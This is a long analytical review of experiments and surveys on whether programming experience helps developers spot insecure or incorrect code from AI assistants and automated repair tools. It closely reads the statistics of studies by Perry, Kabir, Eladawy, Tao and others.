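Participants who used paid Gemini scored higher than the group without AI, by 0.88 points if they had no security experience and by 0.19 points if they had some. The difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance, since its standard error, calculated from the published variances, is about 0.48.

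Jost and colleagues suggest that people with security experience may have been overconfident and so paid less attention, while people without it may have relied more on Gemini or asked it more specific questions about security. Either would have helped them wherever Gemini's advice was better than their own ideas, as it often seems to have been for passwords. Reviewers will also sometimes reject good code because they trust their own knowledge. One participant in the paid group "corrected" a database query that Gemini had written properly, because they remembered a different notation, and then found that Gemini had been right.

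"Security experience" was also a broad category that included anyone who had taken a course or built a security feature. Of the 159 participants, 45 had taken a course, but only ten had worked at a security company and only three had a degree in security. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about security specialists.

### Developers who say their experience helped

Eleven participants in the Gemini groups said that their knowledge or experience let them judge its suggestions. One wrote, "with my experience and skill set, I can strategically test, verify, and take over". Another said, "Based on personal experience, I can identify weak points". By contrast, one participant trusted Gemini's code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was unsafe.

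Jost and colleagues think this kind of checking might explain why experienced participants wrote safer code. The guess is reasonable, but they had only the finished programs, not participants' prompts or Gemini's answers, so they could not tell whether these eleven caught more errors than others did. Participants also overrated their own work. All three groups rated the security of their programs above 5 on average on a seven-point scale, although the programs typically lacked three of the five protections.

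### Why safer code does not show resistance to AI errors

The experiment shows that more experienced people wrote somewhat safer code, but it does not show that they resisted AI errors better. In simplified form, the statistical model was:

log odds of passing a check = a + b × experience + c × AI + other terms

Here b measures how much experience helps and c how much AI helps or harms. The model assumes that experience helps equally with and without AI. Testing whether experience matters more when people use AI would have required another term, d × experience × AI. A positive d would mean that experience makes a bigger difference with AI, as one would expect if experts filter out its mistakes, while a negative d would mean that AI narrows the gap between experts and beginners.

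Without that term, the published model can give the same result in very different situations, as two invented examples show. Because about two thirds of the working programs came from the Gemini groups, an overall odds ratio of 1.23 could arise if experience had no effect without AI and an odds ratio of about 1.37 with it. That would support the view that experience protects people against AI errors. The same overall figure could also arise from odds ratios of 1.50 without AI and 1.11 with it. In that case, experts would still write safer code than beginners, but much of their advantage would disappear once everyone used AI.

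Even with the extra term, the evidence would be indirect. Gemini gave different people different answers, some of them good, and the researchers did not record which flaws came from Gemini and which came from the developers. Gemini also did no measurable harm on average, so experience had no overall harm to reduce.

### Understanding one's own code

*More Code, Less Understanding*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment comparing students and professionals. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers from four companies. Each did two coding tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with AI tools allowed and one without. After each task, they answered questions about their own program, such as where it carried out a certain step or why they had chosen a particular method. An OpenAI model wrote the questions, and the researchers removed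 poor ones and marked the answers.

People completed much more of the work with AI, with a median completeness score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. But they understood the result slightly less well, and the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. After statistical adjustment, AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. The fall appeared in every category of participant, including professionals. This matters because developers who cannot explain a piece of code will struggle to use their expertise to find its faults.

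The experiment can't show whether professionals lost less understanding than students, because the groups did different tasks. Professionals and researchers wrote a gift-list program and extended a Snake game in Python, while the students worked in Java on tasks matched to their courses. The choice of task made a large difference. Bachelor's students' average share of correct answers fell only from 85% without AI to 82% with it, but the researchers who ran the experiment think this was because some of the students' tasks left few design decisions to ask about. Twelve of the 13 master's students had to write a set of tests. Those who worked without AI averaged 93%, and those who used it averaged 55%.

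Each extra year of programming experience multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.16, but the confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.39, so the true effect could be zero. For professional status, the interval ran from 0.4 to more than 5,800, which is too wide to be useful. Like Jost and colleagues, the researchers report no test of whether experience changed the effect of AI. They also measured how well participants understood their own programs, not whether participants noticed wrong AI output.

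### What developers say about trust

Surveys have much larger samples, and they show that experienced developers trust AI less. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output and split the answers by career stage. It defined early-career developers as those with one to five years of work experience, and experienced ones as those with more than ten.

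| Career stage | Highly trust | Trust, highly or somewhat | Distrust, highly or somewhat | Highly distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 6.1% | 37% | 44% | 19.7% |
| Early career | 3.0% | 34% | 43% | 17.5% |
| Mid career | 2.8% | 33% | 46% | 19.7% |
| Experienced | 2.5% | 31% | 47% | 20.7% |

The survey had almost 13,000 experienced respondents and more than 6,000 early-career ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the differences are small. Early-career and experienced developers differ by only three percentage points on overall trust. People learning to code were about as likely to highly distrust AI as people with more than ten years of work experience. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because regular visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out.

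Part of the gap in trust may reflect how often people use AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, and 56% of early-career developers used it daily, compared with 47% of experienced ones. This difference in use could by itself produce a gap in trust of a point or two. It is unclear whether use increases trust or trust increases use, because people who distrust AI have less reason to use it.

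The newest survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), asked a different question. Of some 14,300 respondents, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 12% did not trust it for most work tasks, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow presents this as a large rise in trust, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to more than 87%, but the 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only when they can check it or only for low-risk work. Some of those people might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" the year before.

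*My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports a smaller survey, specifically about security, of 105 developers in mid-2024. About half were not professionals. The share with no confidence at all in the security of AI-generated code was 5% among juniors (at most two years' experience), 14% among those with three to five years, and 15% among seniors, or roughly two, four and five people.

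Senior developers' distrust did not clearly lead them to check more. 39% of seniors said they spent more time on security reviews when they used AI code, compared with 47% of juniors, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Seniors may already review everything carefully and so have less reason to spend extra time on AI code.

The same survey asked people to rate their skill at secure coding with and without AI. Among those with the most experience, 70% called themselves advanced without AI. With AI, 10% called themselves advanced and half called themselves beginners. This group probably had only about ten people. Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that experienced people may be more aware of the security problems in generated code. But if these ratings are accurate, AI may harm experienced developers most, which is the opposite of what this view predicts.

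### Why distrust is weak evidence of detection

A developer can distrust AI in general and still miss the fault in a particular patch. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that stated trust and acceptance can differ widely. General distrust can also make someone reject more patches, both right and wrong, like the invented reviewer Ben, without making them better at telling the two apart.

People also mean different things by trust. When Jost and colleagues asked participants why they trusted Gemini's suggestions, 41 said they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources. When asked about mistrust, 24 said they had checked the suggestions because they did not trust them. The two groups describe much the same behaviour, but survey researchers might count one as trusting and the other as distrustful.

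Developers may also misjudge how AI affects their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Those developers had caught at least some wrong answers, but a survey can't count the ones they accepted without noticing the error.

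## Who took part in the two best-known studies

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had programmers judge ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had participants write security-sensitive code with or without an AI assistant. Both teams recruited mainly students and tested models from 2022 and 2023 that are now long out of date.

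### Twelve people and eight questions

Kabir and colleagues first put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. They checked the answers by hand and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Many of the mistakes came from misunderstanding the question. For example, when one person asked why the file upload area on a web page did not work, ChatGPT suggested causes such as a wrong file path, but the upload area only needed an identifier in the page's code.

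The researchers then recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. They had been programming for three to eight years. Eight rated themselves proficient, three competent and one a beginner, and nobody claimed to be an expert.

Each participant had 20 minutes to work through questions from a set of eight taken from Stack Overflow, and got through about five on average. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one, in random order and with the same formatting, and rated both for correctness on a five-point scale. They also chose the answer they preferred and guessed which one came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants could search the web and run the code, but could not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

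Participants preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.82%. They also rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 on average against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77.27% were wrong, but most of ChatGPT's answers to these questions were wrong. If participants had seen all eight questions equally often and chosen at random, 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. So there is no sign that they favoured ChatGPT more when it was right, but with so few people, the excess over 62.5% is too small to suggest that they were drawn to its errors.

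Preferring an answer is closer to accepting it than to detecting its errors, which the researchers measured separately. Participants failed to identify wrong answers 39.34% of the time. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 80.75% of the time, so they probably missed many errors in text they took to be machine-written. The paper does not report how often they wrongly doubted ChatGPT's correct answers, so we can't calculate d′.

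### Expertise and the missed errors

In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe wrong answers. This gives some support to the argument that fluent text misleads reviewers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between participants' topic expertise and the errors they had missed.

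The test was too weak to show that expertise protects nobody, and the six participants who blamed their lack of expertise may well have been right. Participants rated their own familiarity with each topic, and none had more than eight years' programming experience. They could also skip questions on topics they did not know, which probably removed some of the least expert judgements. The study produced only 56 pairs of ratings, with several from each person, and the paper does not report how strong the relationship was.

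All participants checked at least one answer by trying out its code, ten looked for flaws in the reasoning, and seven looked up terms they did not know. Kabir and colleagues observed that people often missed errors when checking an answer required running code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation. Participants had about four minutes for each pair of answers, so some may have missed errors because they ran out of time, not because they trusted ChatGPT too much.

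Because only one participant worked in industry, we can't tell from the study how often professionals miss wrong answers, or whether they miss fewer than students do. Kabir and colleagues don't claim to have shown either. They chose the free version of ChatGPT to cover programmers of all levels, including students and freelancers.

The 52% error rate is also specific to GPT-3.5. The researchers gave its successor, GPT-4, 21 of the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a lower error rate does not by itself make the remaining errors easier to notice.

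### Forty-seven people writing secure code

Perry and colleagues recruited students at two large US universities and professional programmers at four companies. After exclusions, 47 participants remained, of whom 66% were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professionals. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them access to an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 had no AI tool. Everyone could search the web.

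Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks, which the researchers introduced as security-related. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague. The other five asked participants to:

- encrypt and decrypt text with a given key, in Python;
- sign a message with a given key, in Python;
- open a file, but only if it lies inside a permitted folder, in Python;
- add a student's name and age to a database, in JavaScript;
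- turn a number into text with commas, such as "7,000,000", in C.

The table shows the share of each group whose answer had no security mistakes. It includes some answers that did not work properly.

| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% |
| Signing | 3% | 21% |
| Permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Database | 36% | 50% |
| Number in C | 21% | 14% |

The AI group was significantly more likely to use trivial ciphers in the encryption task, such as replacing each letter with another. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only whether a path began with the permitted folder's name. A path such as "/safedir/../secrets" passes that check but leads out of the folder, because ".." means "go up one level". Participants who avoided this mistake either already knew how to resolve such paths or learned how from a web search.

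On the C task, the AI group was more likely to let numbers overflow the space set aside for them, but overall the two groups' code was about equally secure. Nobody copied the assistant's output directly, partly because it often returned code in JavaScript or another language instead of C.

The database result is unclear because the paper gives two different figures for the control group. In the text, 36% of the AI group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But in the results table, the control group's figure is 21%, which is three people instead of one, and the difference would then not be significant. The size of the AI effect in the paper's regression for this task also fits three people much better than one.

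On each of the five tasks, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Among people who wrote insecure encryption, Perry and colleagues found an average rating of 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Only 14% of the control group wrote insecure encryption, so the 2.0 average probably comes from just two people. The pattern across all five tasks is better evidence that the assistant raised confidence.

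### A signing task and 44 years of programming

The signing task shows how an experienced programmer can check AI code carefully and still miss the fault. A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The method in this task, called ECDSA, picks a new secret number k for each signature and uses it to calculate:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here h is a number computed from the message, r is a number derived from k, and d is the secret key. The real calculation uses remainders from division by a large fixed number, but the logic is the same. The signature contains r and s, and anyone with the message can compute h, so anyone who can predict k can solve for d and forge signatures. A signature made with a predictable k still passes every test of whether signing works.

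One participant in the AI group, a man aged 65 to 74, had programmed for 44 years but had never taken a security class. The assistant gave him code that did not load the "ecdsa" library. He worked this out from the error messages, added the missing line, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed them. Perry and colleagues judged it correct but insecure. The fault must have been a poor source of randomness for k, since that was the only fault they found in any working answer to this task.

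His experience probably helped him get the code running, but his tests could not reveal this fault. The documentation might have, because the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure.

Another participant in the AI group had programmed for 48 years, held a doctorate and had taken a security class. On the encryption task, the assistant gave him code that used a sound method but did not return the tag that the method produces for detecting tampering. He took the omission to mean that he didn't need the tag, and submitted the code.

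These two participants had by far the longest experience in the study, and both accepted flawed AI code. That supports the claim that experienced people also make this error, but it does not show that they make it as often as others or that the assistant caused it. On the signing task, 61% of the AI group and 64% of the control group submitted code whose only security fault was poor randomness. The AI group had fewer secure answers, but it had more answers that the researchers could not classify (36%, compared with 14%), for example because the code was missing or did not run.

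### Seven professionals, six of them with the assistant

Perry and colleagues class 15% of their participants as professionals. These were seven people who were not students. Six had the AI assistant and one did not, so any estimate of how it affected professionals would compare six people with one. Two of the seven were men with more than 40 years' experience. The other five were aged 18 to 24 and had programmed for four to eight years.

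The participants had more work experience than this suggests, because 21 of the students also described their programming experience as professional. The paper does not report how much professional experience these students had, and for some it may have been a single internship. It also does not compare them with the other students.

To separate the effect of the assistant from participants' backgrounds, the researchers fitted a regression for each task and another for all five together. The pooled model gave these results:

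| Factor | Odds of a secure answer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Having the AI assistant | multiplied by 0.53 | 0.056 |
| Never having taken a security class | multiplied by 0.52 | 0.049 |
| Not being a student | multiplied by 0.44 | 0.113 |
| More years of programming | higher | 0.059 |

The assistant was associated with roughly half the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence may be weaker than that suggests, because each person contributed up to five answers and the paper does not mention adjusting for this. In the separate models, the AI effect came closest to significance on encryption, but its p-value of 0.018 was above the threshold of 0.01 that applied after correcting for five tests. The paper's claim that the AI group wrote "significantly less secure code" rests mainly on simpler comparisons of particular outcomes, such as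 the share of insecure encryption.

The results for experience are hard to interpret. More years of programming was associated with more secure answers and being a non-student with fewer, but neither result was statistically significant. The two men with more than 40 years' experience heavily affect both estimates, because both were non-students and nobody else had programmed for more than 15 years. On the signing task, the model's estimate for non-students was unusable because its standard error was about 40 million, which usually means that nobody in one of the groups succeeded.

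Like Jost and colleagues' model, this model has no term for an interaction between AI and experience. Adding the term would have helped little for professionals, because the control group had only one professional.

### Less copying on some tasks

The table shows the share of the assistant's outputs that participants pasted into their own code. This is Perry and colleagues' most direct evidence that a relevant background changes how people treat AI output.

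| Task | No security experience | Security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Permitted folder | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number in C | 0% | 0% |

People with security experience copied much less on the encryption and database tasks, but not on the others. This is possibly because anyone who knows what to look for can see a weak cipher or an unsafe database command in the code, whereas the fault in the signing task lay in how a library chose its random numbers. The paper does not report whether any of these differences were statistically significant. It also does not define security experience for this comparison. If security experience means having taken a security class, which is what the participant list records, only ten of the 33 people with the assistant had it.

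Copying measures acceptance, but the regressions suggest that it is a poor guide to who wrote secure code. On the database task, people who had taken a security class were no more likely to write secure code, although those with security experience copied far less. On the folder task, the two groups copied equally rarely, but people who had taken a class wrote more secure code (p = 0.028, which was also not significant after correction). The comparison is inexact because the regressions also include the control group. Still, we can't assume that people who copied less had spotted more faults.

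### How students became "developers"

Perry and colleagues list the large share of students among their participants as an important limitation. They suggest that software developers may have stronger security backgrounds and more reason to test their code, and they warn mainly about inexperienced developers. Some later papers are less cautious. For example, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, describes the study as finding that "developers" wrote less secure code with an assistant and were more likely to think it secure.

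In *Insecure by design?* (January 2026), Glas, Nirschl and colleagues wrote that even experienced developers risk over-trusting AI-generated code. They cited Perry and colleagues for the point that developers often assume the AI "knows better". The closest remark in Perry and colleagues' paper comes from an undergraduate, who trusted the assistant to know more JavaScript than she did because she was very weak at it.

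Glas and colleagues may still be right about experienced developers, and the two men with more than 40 years' experience are examples of the problem they describe. But an experiment with seven professionals can't establish how common that problem is among experienced developers.

### Codex and a shopping list in C

Other experiments on whether AI assistance makes code less secure have reached different results. The earliest is *Lost at C* by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), which Perry and colleagues cite. Its 58 participants were 33 undergraduates, 23 postgraduates and two people in an "other" category that included recent graduates. Of those who answered a question about their experience, more than half had never written the kind of C program the study assigned. Half of the participants used an assistant built on a smaller version of Codex, and half worked without one.

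They had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory can create serious security flaws. Three of the researchers then read all the code together without knowing who had written it.

Sandoval and colleagues tested whether any harm from the assistant was small enough to tolerate. They set the limit at 10% more severe flaws per line of code than in the control group, and acknowledged that this was a matter of judgement. They could rule out a larger increase for code that compiled (p = 0.04). For code that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

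The result also depended on the measure. The assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line, but it also wrote more lines. Its number of severe flaws per working function was slightly higher, at 2.24 compared with 2.14.

The researchers also traced 63% of the assisted group's flaws to code the students had typed themselves and 36% to suggestions they had accepted, sometimes with changes. These percentages roughly matched how much of the code came from each source, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as the students' own. For one common memory flaw, the students who accepted the largest number of faulty suggestions also had the most flaws in their final programs.

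Sandoval and colleagues defend their use of students by citing earlier research that found no difference between students and experienced developers in security-aware coding. That research may justify using students to study how people write code, but it doesn't show that students and professionals respond to AI suggestions in the same way.

In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back at the experiment and points out that C programmers make so many mistakes, with or without help, that a difference between the groups could be hard to see. He also stresses that "'No worse than control' is not 'safe'", and that a web application might give the opposite result. Perry and colleagues' results fit this, since C was the only language where their AI group did not do worse.

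### Copilot on an easier and a harder problem

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2024), Asare, Asokan and Nagappan tested GitHub Copilot with 25 people: 19 graduate students, four undergraduates and two professionals. Each participant solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. The easier problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to process a file of transactions. The researchers told everyone to write secure code and scored each program from 0 to 100 by how many of the possible flaws it avoided.

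On the easier problem, the median score was about 82 with and without Copilot. On the harder one, it was about 54 with Copilot and 42 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asare and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people who struggle with a problem stop thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as before. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it.

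Participants accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions and edited about a fifth of those they accepted. The resulting programs were not measurably less secure, although the high acceptance rate could suggest over-trust. The researchers did not test whether experience made a difference, and they could have learned little about professionals from the two who took part.

### Professional freelancers and security APIs

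*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) was the first of these experiments to recruit only professionals. Its participants were 44 developers hired through the marketplace Freelancer, all with at least a year's experience of Java. Its table of earlier work lists the participants in the studies by Perry and colleagues and by Asare and colleagues as "students/professionals", although 85% and 92% of them, respectively, were students.

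Security APIs are ready-made functions for jobs such as encrypting a connection, and they protect users only if developers call them correctly. Each participant did two tasks in Java, one with Copilot and one without, in two hours total. The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The second was to write code that uses the OAuth standard to ask for permission to read a user's Gmail inbox. The researchers told participants that they would assess the code for both function and security. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper came out.

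For the harder task, a Gmail program, 20 of 22 participants produced a working solution with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

On the connection task, 18 of the 22 people using Copilot allowed outdated and insecure versions of the encryption protocol, as did 19 of the 22 working without it. Nobody checked that the server's certificate, the document that proves its identity, belonged to the server they meant to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for a different server could therefore have intercepted the connection. On the Gmail task, every program the researchers assessed lacked several protections, including a random value that ties Google's reply to the user's request.

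Most participants still believed that they had solved the tasks securely. Only one of the 22 Copilot users disagreed that they had done so on the connection task, and two disagreed on the Gmail task. Among those without Copilot, three disagreed on the connection task and five on the Gmail task. The difference was not statistically significant, so these professionals overrated code written without AI about as much as code written with it. By contrast, Perry and colleagues found that their participants, who were mainly students, were more confident with the assistant on every task.

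Participants could have got some of the missing protections by asking Copilot about security, but only two deliberately did so. Both had rated their familiarity with the relevant security protocol as high or very high. One asked Copilot to check the connection code again, and it removed a setting that accepted any certificate. The other asked for a security review of a finished Gmail program, received several recommendations and submitted the program without acting on them.

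The researchers later reopened the 38 Copilot conversations they still had and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing server checks. On the Gmail task, it advised people to protect stored passwords and tokens but did not mention several of the other protections.

This experiment gives much better evidence about professionals than the two well-known ones. It shows that professionals accept insecure AI code and believe it is secure, even when they know someone will assess its security. It does not show that Copilot made their code worse. Jost and colleagues, whose participants were mostly freelancers, also found no significant effect of AI on security. In Oh and colleagues' study, professionals did worse on some tasks with AI, but the researchers had set up the tools to give insecure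 advice.

The experiment doesn't show whether experience protects people, however. More experienced programmers were significantly more likely to get the Gmail program working, and people who had used the relevant API before were somewhat less likely to allow outdated encryption, though the second difference could be due to chance. For most of the other flaws, nearly everyone failed regardless of background, so there was almost no difference between experienced developers and the rest to measure.

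## Whether experienced developers recognise wrong patches that pass the tests

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to write new code. Someone reviewing a bug fix must instead decide whether a patch repairs a reported fault, knowing that the patch passes a test the fault had caused to fail. Researchers were studying this task before AI chatbots existed because automated repair tools are older.

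### How repair tools arrive at wrong patches

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, describe how a typical repair tool works. It runs the program's tests to find the lines most likely to contain the fault, changes those lines in many ways, and reruns the tests on each altered program. Any version that passes them all counts as a plausible patch. The tests are usually the tool's only guide to what the program should do, so it can't distinguish a real repair from a change that happens to pass them.

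Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, describe a bug in Apache Commons Math, a Java library. One function compares two samples and returns a p-value. For two samples of 1,500 numbers each, it multiplies the sample sizes to get 2,250,000, and later multiplies that by 3,001. The result, about 6.75 billion, exceeds the limit of about 2.15 billion for Java's ordinary integer type, so it wraps round to a negative number. The calculation then fails when the program tries to take the square root. The correct repair is to store the first product in a type that can hold larger numbers.

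A repair tool called CURE produced thousands of candidate patches for this fault, and 33 of them passed every test. One replaced the product of the two sample sizes with four times the first, which is 6,000. This stops the overflow, but the function now returns a p-value of 2 for these samples, and a probability can't be greater than 1. The patch passes because the test checks only that the p-value is above 0.1.

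Newer agents built on large language models can read the bug report and the surrounding code, but they also rely on tests, including ones they write themselves. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, a 2025 study of two such agents running on models that are now old, measured how often patches passed the agent's own test for the fault but failed the project's tests. The rate was 17 to 26% for SWE-agent, which decides its own steps, and 4 to 5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure.

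### Forty students and nine Java faults

Eladawy and colleagues tested what people do when they receive an overfitting patch. Each of the 40 participants tried to fix four faults, drawn at random from nine real ones in open-source Java projects, and had about 30 minutes per fault. The researchers chose faults that a developer could repair in one place, such as a missing check for an empty value or a wrong comparison.

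For one fault, the participant received no suggestion. For the other three, they received an overfitting patch from a repair tool, a correct patch from a repair tool, or the project developers' own patch. The order was random. The repair tools were TBar, SimFix and Recoder, none of which is a large language model.

Participants could run the tests, edit the code and search the internet. The researchers warned them that a fix could pass all the tests without being correct, but did not tell them who or what had written a suggestion. Afterwards, the researchers compared the submitted fixes with known patches, ran additional tests and examined the few remaining cases by hand.

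| Suggestion | Correct fix | Overfitting fix | Fix that failed a test | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitting patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct machine patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' own patch | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows add up to more than 40 because, for one fault, the machine's correct patch was identical to the developers' patch. The researchers counted those nine attempts in both rows.

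With no suggestion, 15 attempts produced a correct fix and 25 did not, which gives odds of 0.6. With an overfitting patch, 8 attempts succeeded and 32 did not, which gives odds of 0.25, a fall of 58% (an odds ratio of about 0.42). The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between participants and between faults, estimated a fall of 65%, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.081).

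The paper describes this as a 65% fall in the probability of success, but the figure refers to odds. The success rate fell from 37.5% to 20%, a drop of a little under half. The paper also says that a correct machine patch made people 140 times more likely to succeed, but the 140-fold rise in its model was in the odds. The success rate rose from 37.5% to 98%.

The evidence that wrong patches lead to wrong fixes is much stronger (p < 0.0001). Overfitting fixes rose from six to 27 between the two conditions, while attempts that ended with no fix fell by 12, correct fixes by seven and fixes that failed a test by two. So the wrong patch seems to have done much of its harm by leading people to submit a wrong fix when they would otherwise have submitted nothing. In a real project, that could be worse than an unfinished task, because everyone may believe the fault is gone.

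### Doubts that did not stop the submission

After each task, participants rated the suggestion from 0 to 10. Overfitting patches averaged 6.05, correct machine patches 8.75 and the developers' patches 8.17. One participant wrote that a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease", and another had a "suspicion that the patch was not correct".

The lower ratings show that participants could distinguish the two kinds of patch to some extent, but not how many participants had detected a fault. A score of six could mean "probably right but clumsy" or "I have no idea". Some people may have submitted a patch they suspected was wrong because time was running out and they had nothing better. The paper reports average ratings without matching them to what each person submitted, so it doesn't show how common this was.

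Eladawy and colleagues also asked participants to explain the fault. Participants failed to show that they understood it in 30 of 40 cases after receiving an overfitting patch, compared with 27 of 89 after receiving a correct one. Unlike a correct patch, which shows where the problem lies, a wrong patch may direct attention elsewhere. When participants did not understand the fault, they submitted the suggestion about three quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

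Participants did not know where the patches came from, so the experiment measures how people respond to a ready-made patch, not how much they trust machines. Knowing the source could have made them more or less careful. *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022), a review of repair research, mentions an experiment in which people trusted repairs more when they thought a human had made them. Telling Eladawy and colleagues' participants that a tool had written the patches might therefore have made them more careful.

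### No sign that experience helped

The researchers were looking for ways to reduce the harm from overfitting patches, so they tested whether experience helped. They checked whether people with more years of programming succeeded more often with each kind of suggestion, and whether their ratings distinguished good patches from bad ones more clearly. They also checked whether experience predicted submitting a fix, submitting a correct one or finishing sooner. They found no statistically significant relationship in any of these analyses.

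The paper's abstract describes this as no significant difference in how automated program repair affects "novice and experienced developers". But all 40 participants were students on two university software engineering courses. Their programming experience ranged from 1 to 41 years, with a median of six, and their median experience of Java, the language of all nine faults, was under two years. The comparison was therefore mostly between students with a few years of programming experience and students with somewhat more.

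One participant is listed as having 41 years' experience, but the oldest age the researchers recorded was 34. Either this person was one of the 13 whose ages they failed to collect, or the figure is a mistake. That value probably accounts for more than half of the variation in experience, so any result about experience depends heavily on one person.

A few extra years of programming did not visibly help these students tell good patches from bad, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. The researchers suggest that novices may already be well equipped to make this distinction, which is a generous reading given that 27 of 40 attempts with a wrong patch ended in an overfitting fix.

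### Engineers did better overall, but bad patches hurt them too

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014) recruited 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies and 23 workers, mostly developers, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants tried to fix up to five real Java bugs. For each bug, they received either the name of the faulty method or one of two machine-generated patches.

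Both patches for each fault had passed the project's tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked how acceptable the patches were, and Tao and colleagues called the better-ranked one "high-quality" and the other "low-quality". *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five faults.

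Of the fixes participants submitted, 48% were correct when they knew only which method was faulty, 71% when they had the high-quality patch and 33% when they had the low-quality one. The order was the same among engineers, students and Mechanical Turk workers. Experience therefore did not fully protect the engineers from a bad suggestion, although the fall from 48% to 33% was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors (p = 0.09).

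After adjustment, engineers' odds of a correct fix were still about 2.8 times the students' (p = 0.02), and each additional year of Java experience raised the odds by about 13%. Unlike several later researchers, Tao and colleagues also tested for an interaction. They found no significant sign that the type of hint affected engineers, students and Mechanical Turk workers differently (p = 0.57), or that its effect depended on years of Java experience (p = 0.55).

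The averages are consistent with this. Participants with above-average Java experience got 60% of their fixes right when they knew only the method and 45% when they had the low-quality patch. The high-quality patch raised their rate to 76%. It helped less experienced participants more, raising their rate from 44% to 74%.

The engineers' overall advantage may be exaggerated, however, because participants could skip faults and the percentages count only submitted fixes. The students, who worked in supervised sessions, submitted 216 of a possible 220 fixes, while the engineers, who worked online, submitted 68 of 140. If the engineers skipped the faults they found hardest, their success rate would overstate their ability. The analysis allowed for some faults being harder than others, but not for each engineer choosing the ones that suited them.

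The engineers submitted only 68 fixes across three kinds of hint, so probably about 23 with each. The study did not record how many people handed in the low-quality patch unchanged, or whether they thought it was correct. So it shows that a bad patch can make professionals' work worse, but not how often they fail to recognise one.

### Choosing among patches that all pass

Some repair tools return several plausible patches and leave the developer to choose. Cambronero and colleagues gave 12 doctoral students at MIT two faults in C programs, one in a library for image files and one in the programming language PHP. All the students had programmed for at least four years, and some had worked in industry. Six received five patches for each fault. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The other six students received only the location of the faulty line.

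The students with patches did not produce more correct fixes or work faster than the others. Seven of their 12 submissions were unchanged copies of a supplied patch, and one was a slightly altered version. Few of these used the correct patch. In five cases, the student settled on the first patch they applied and made no further changes.

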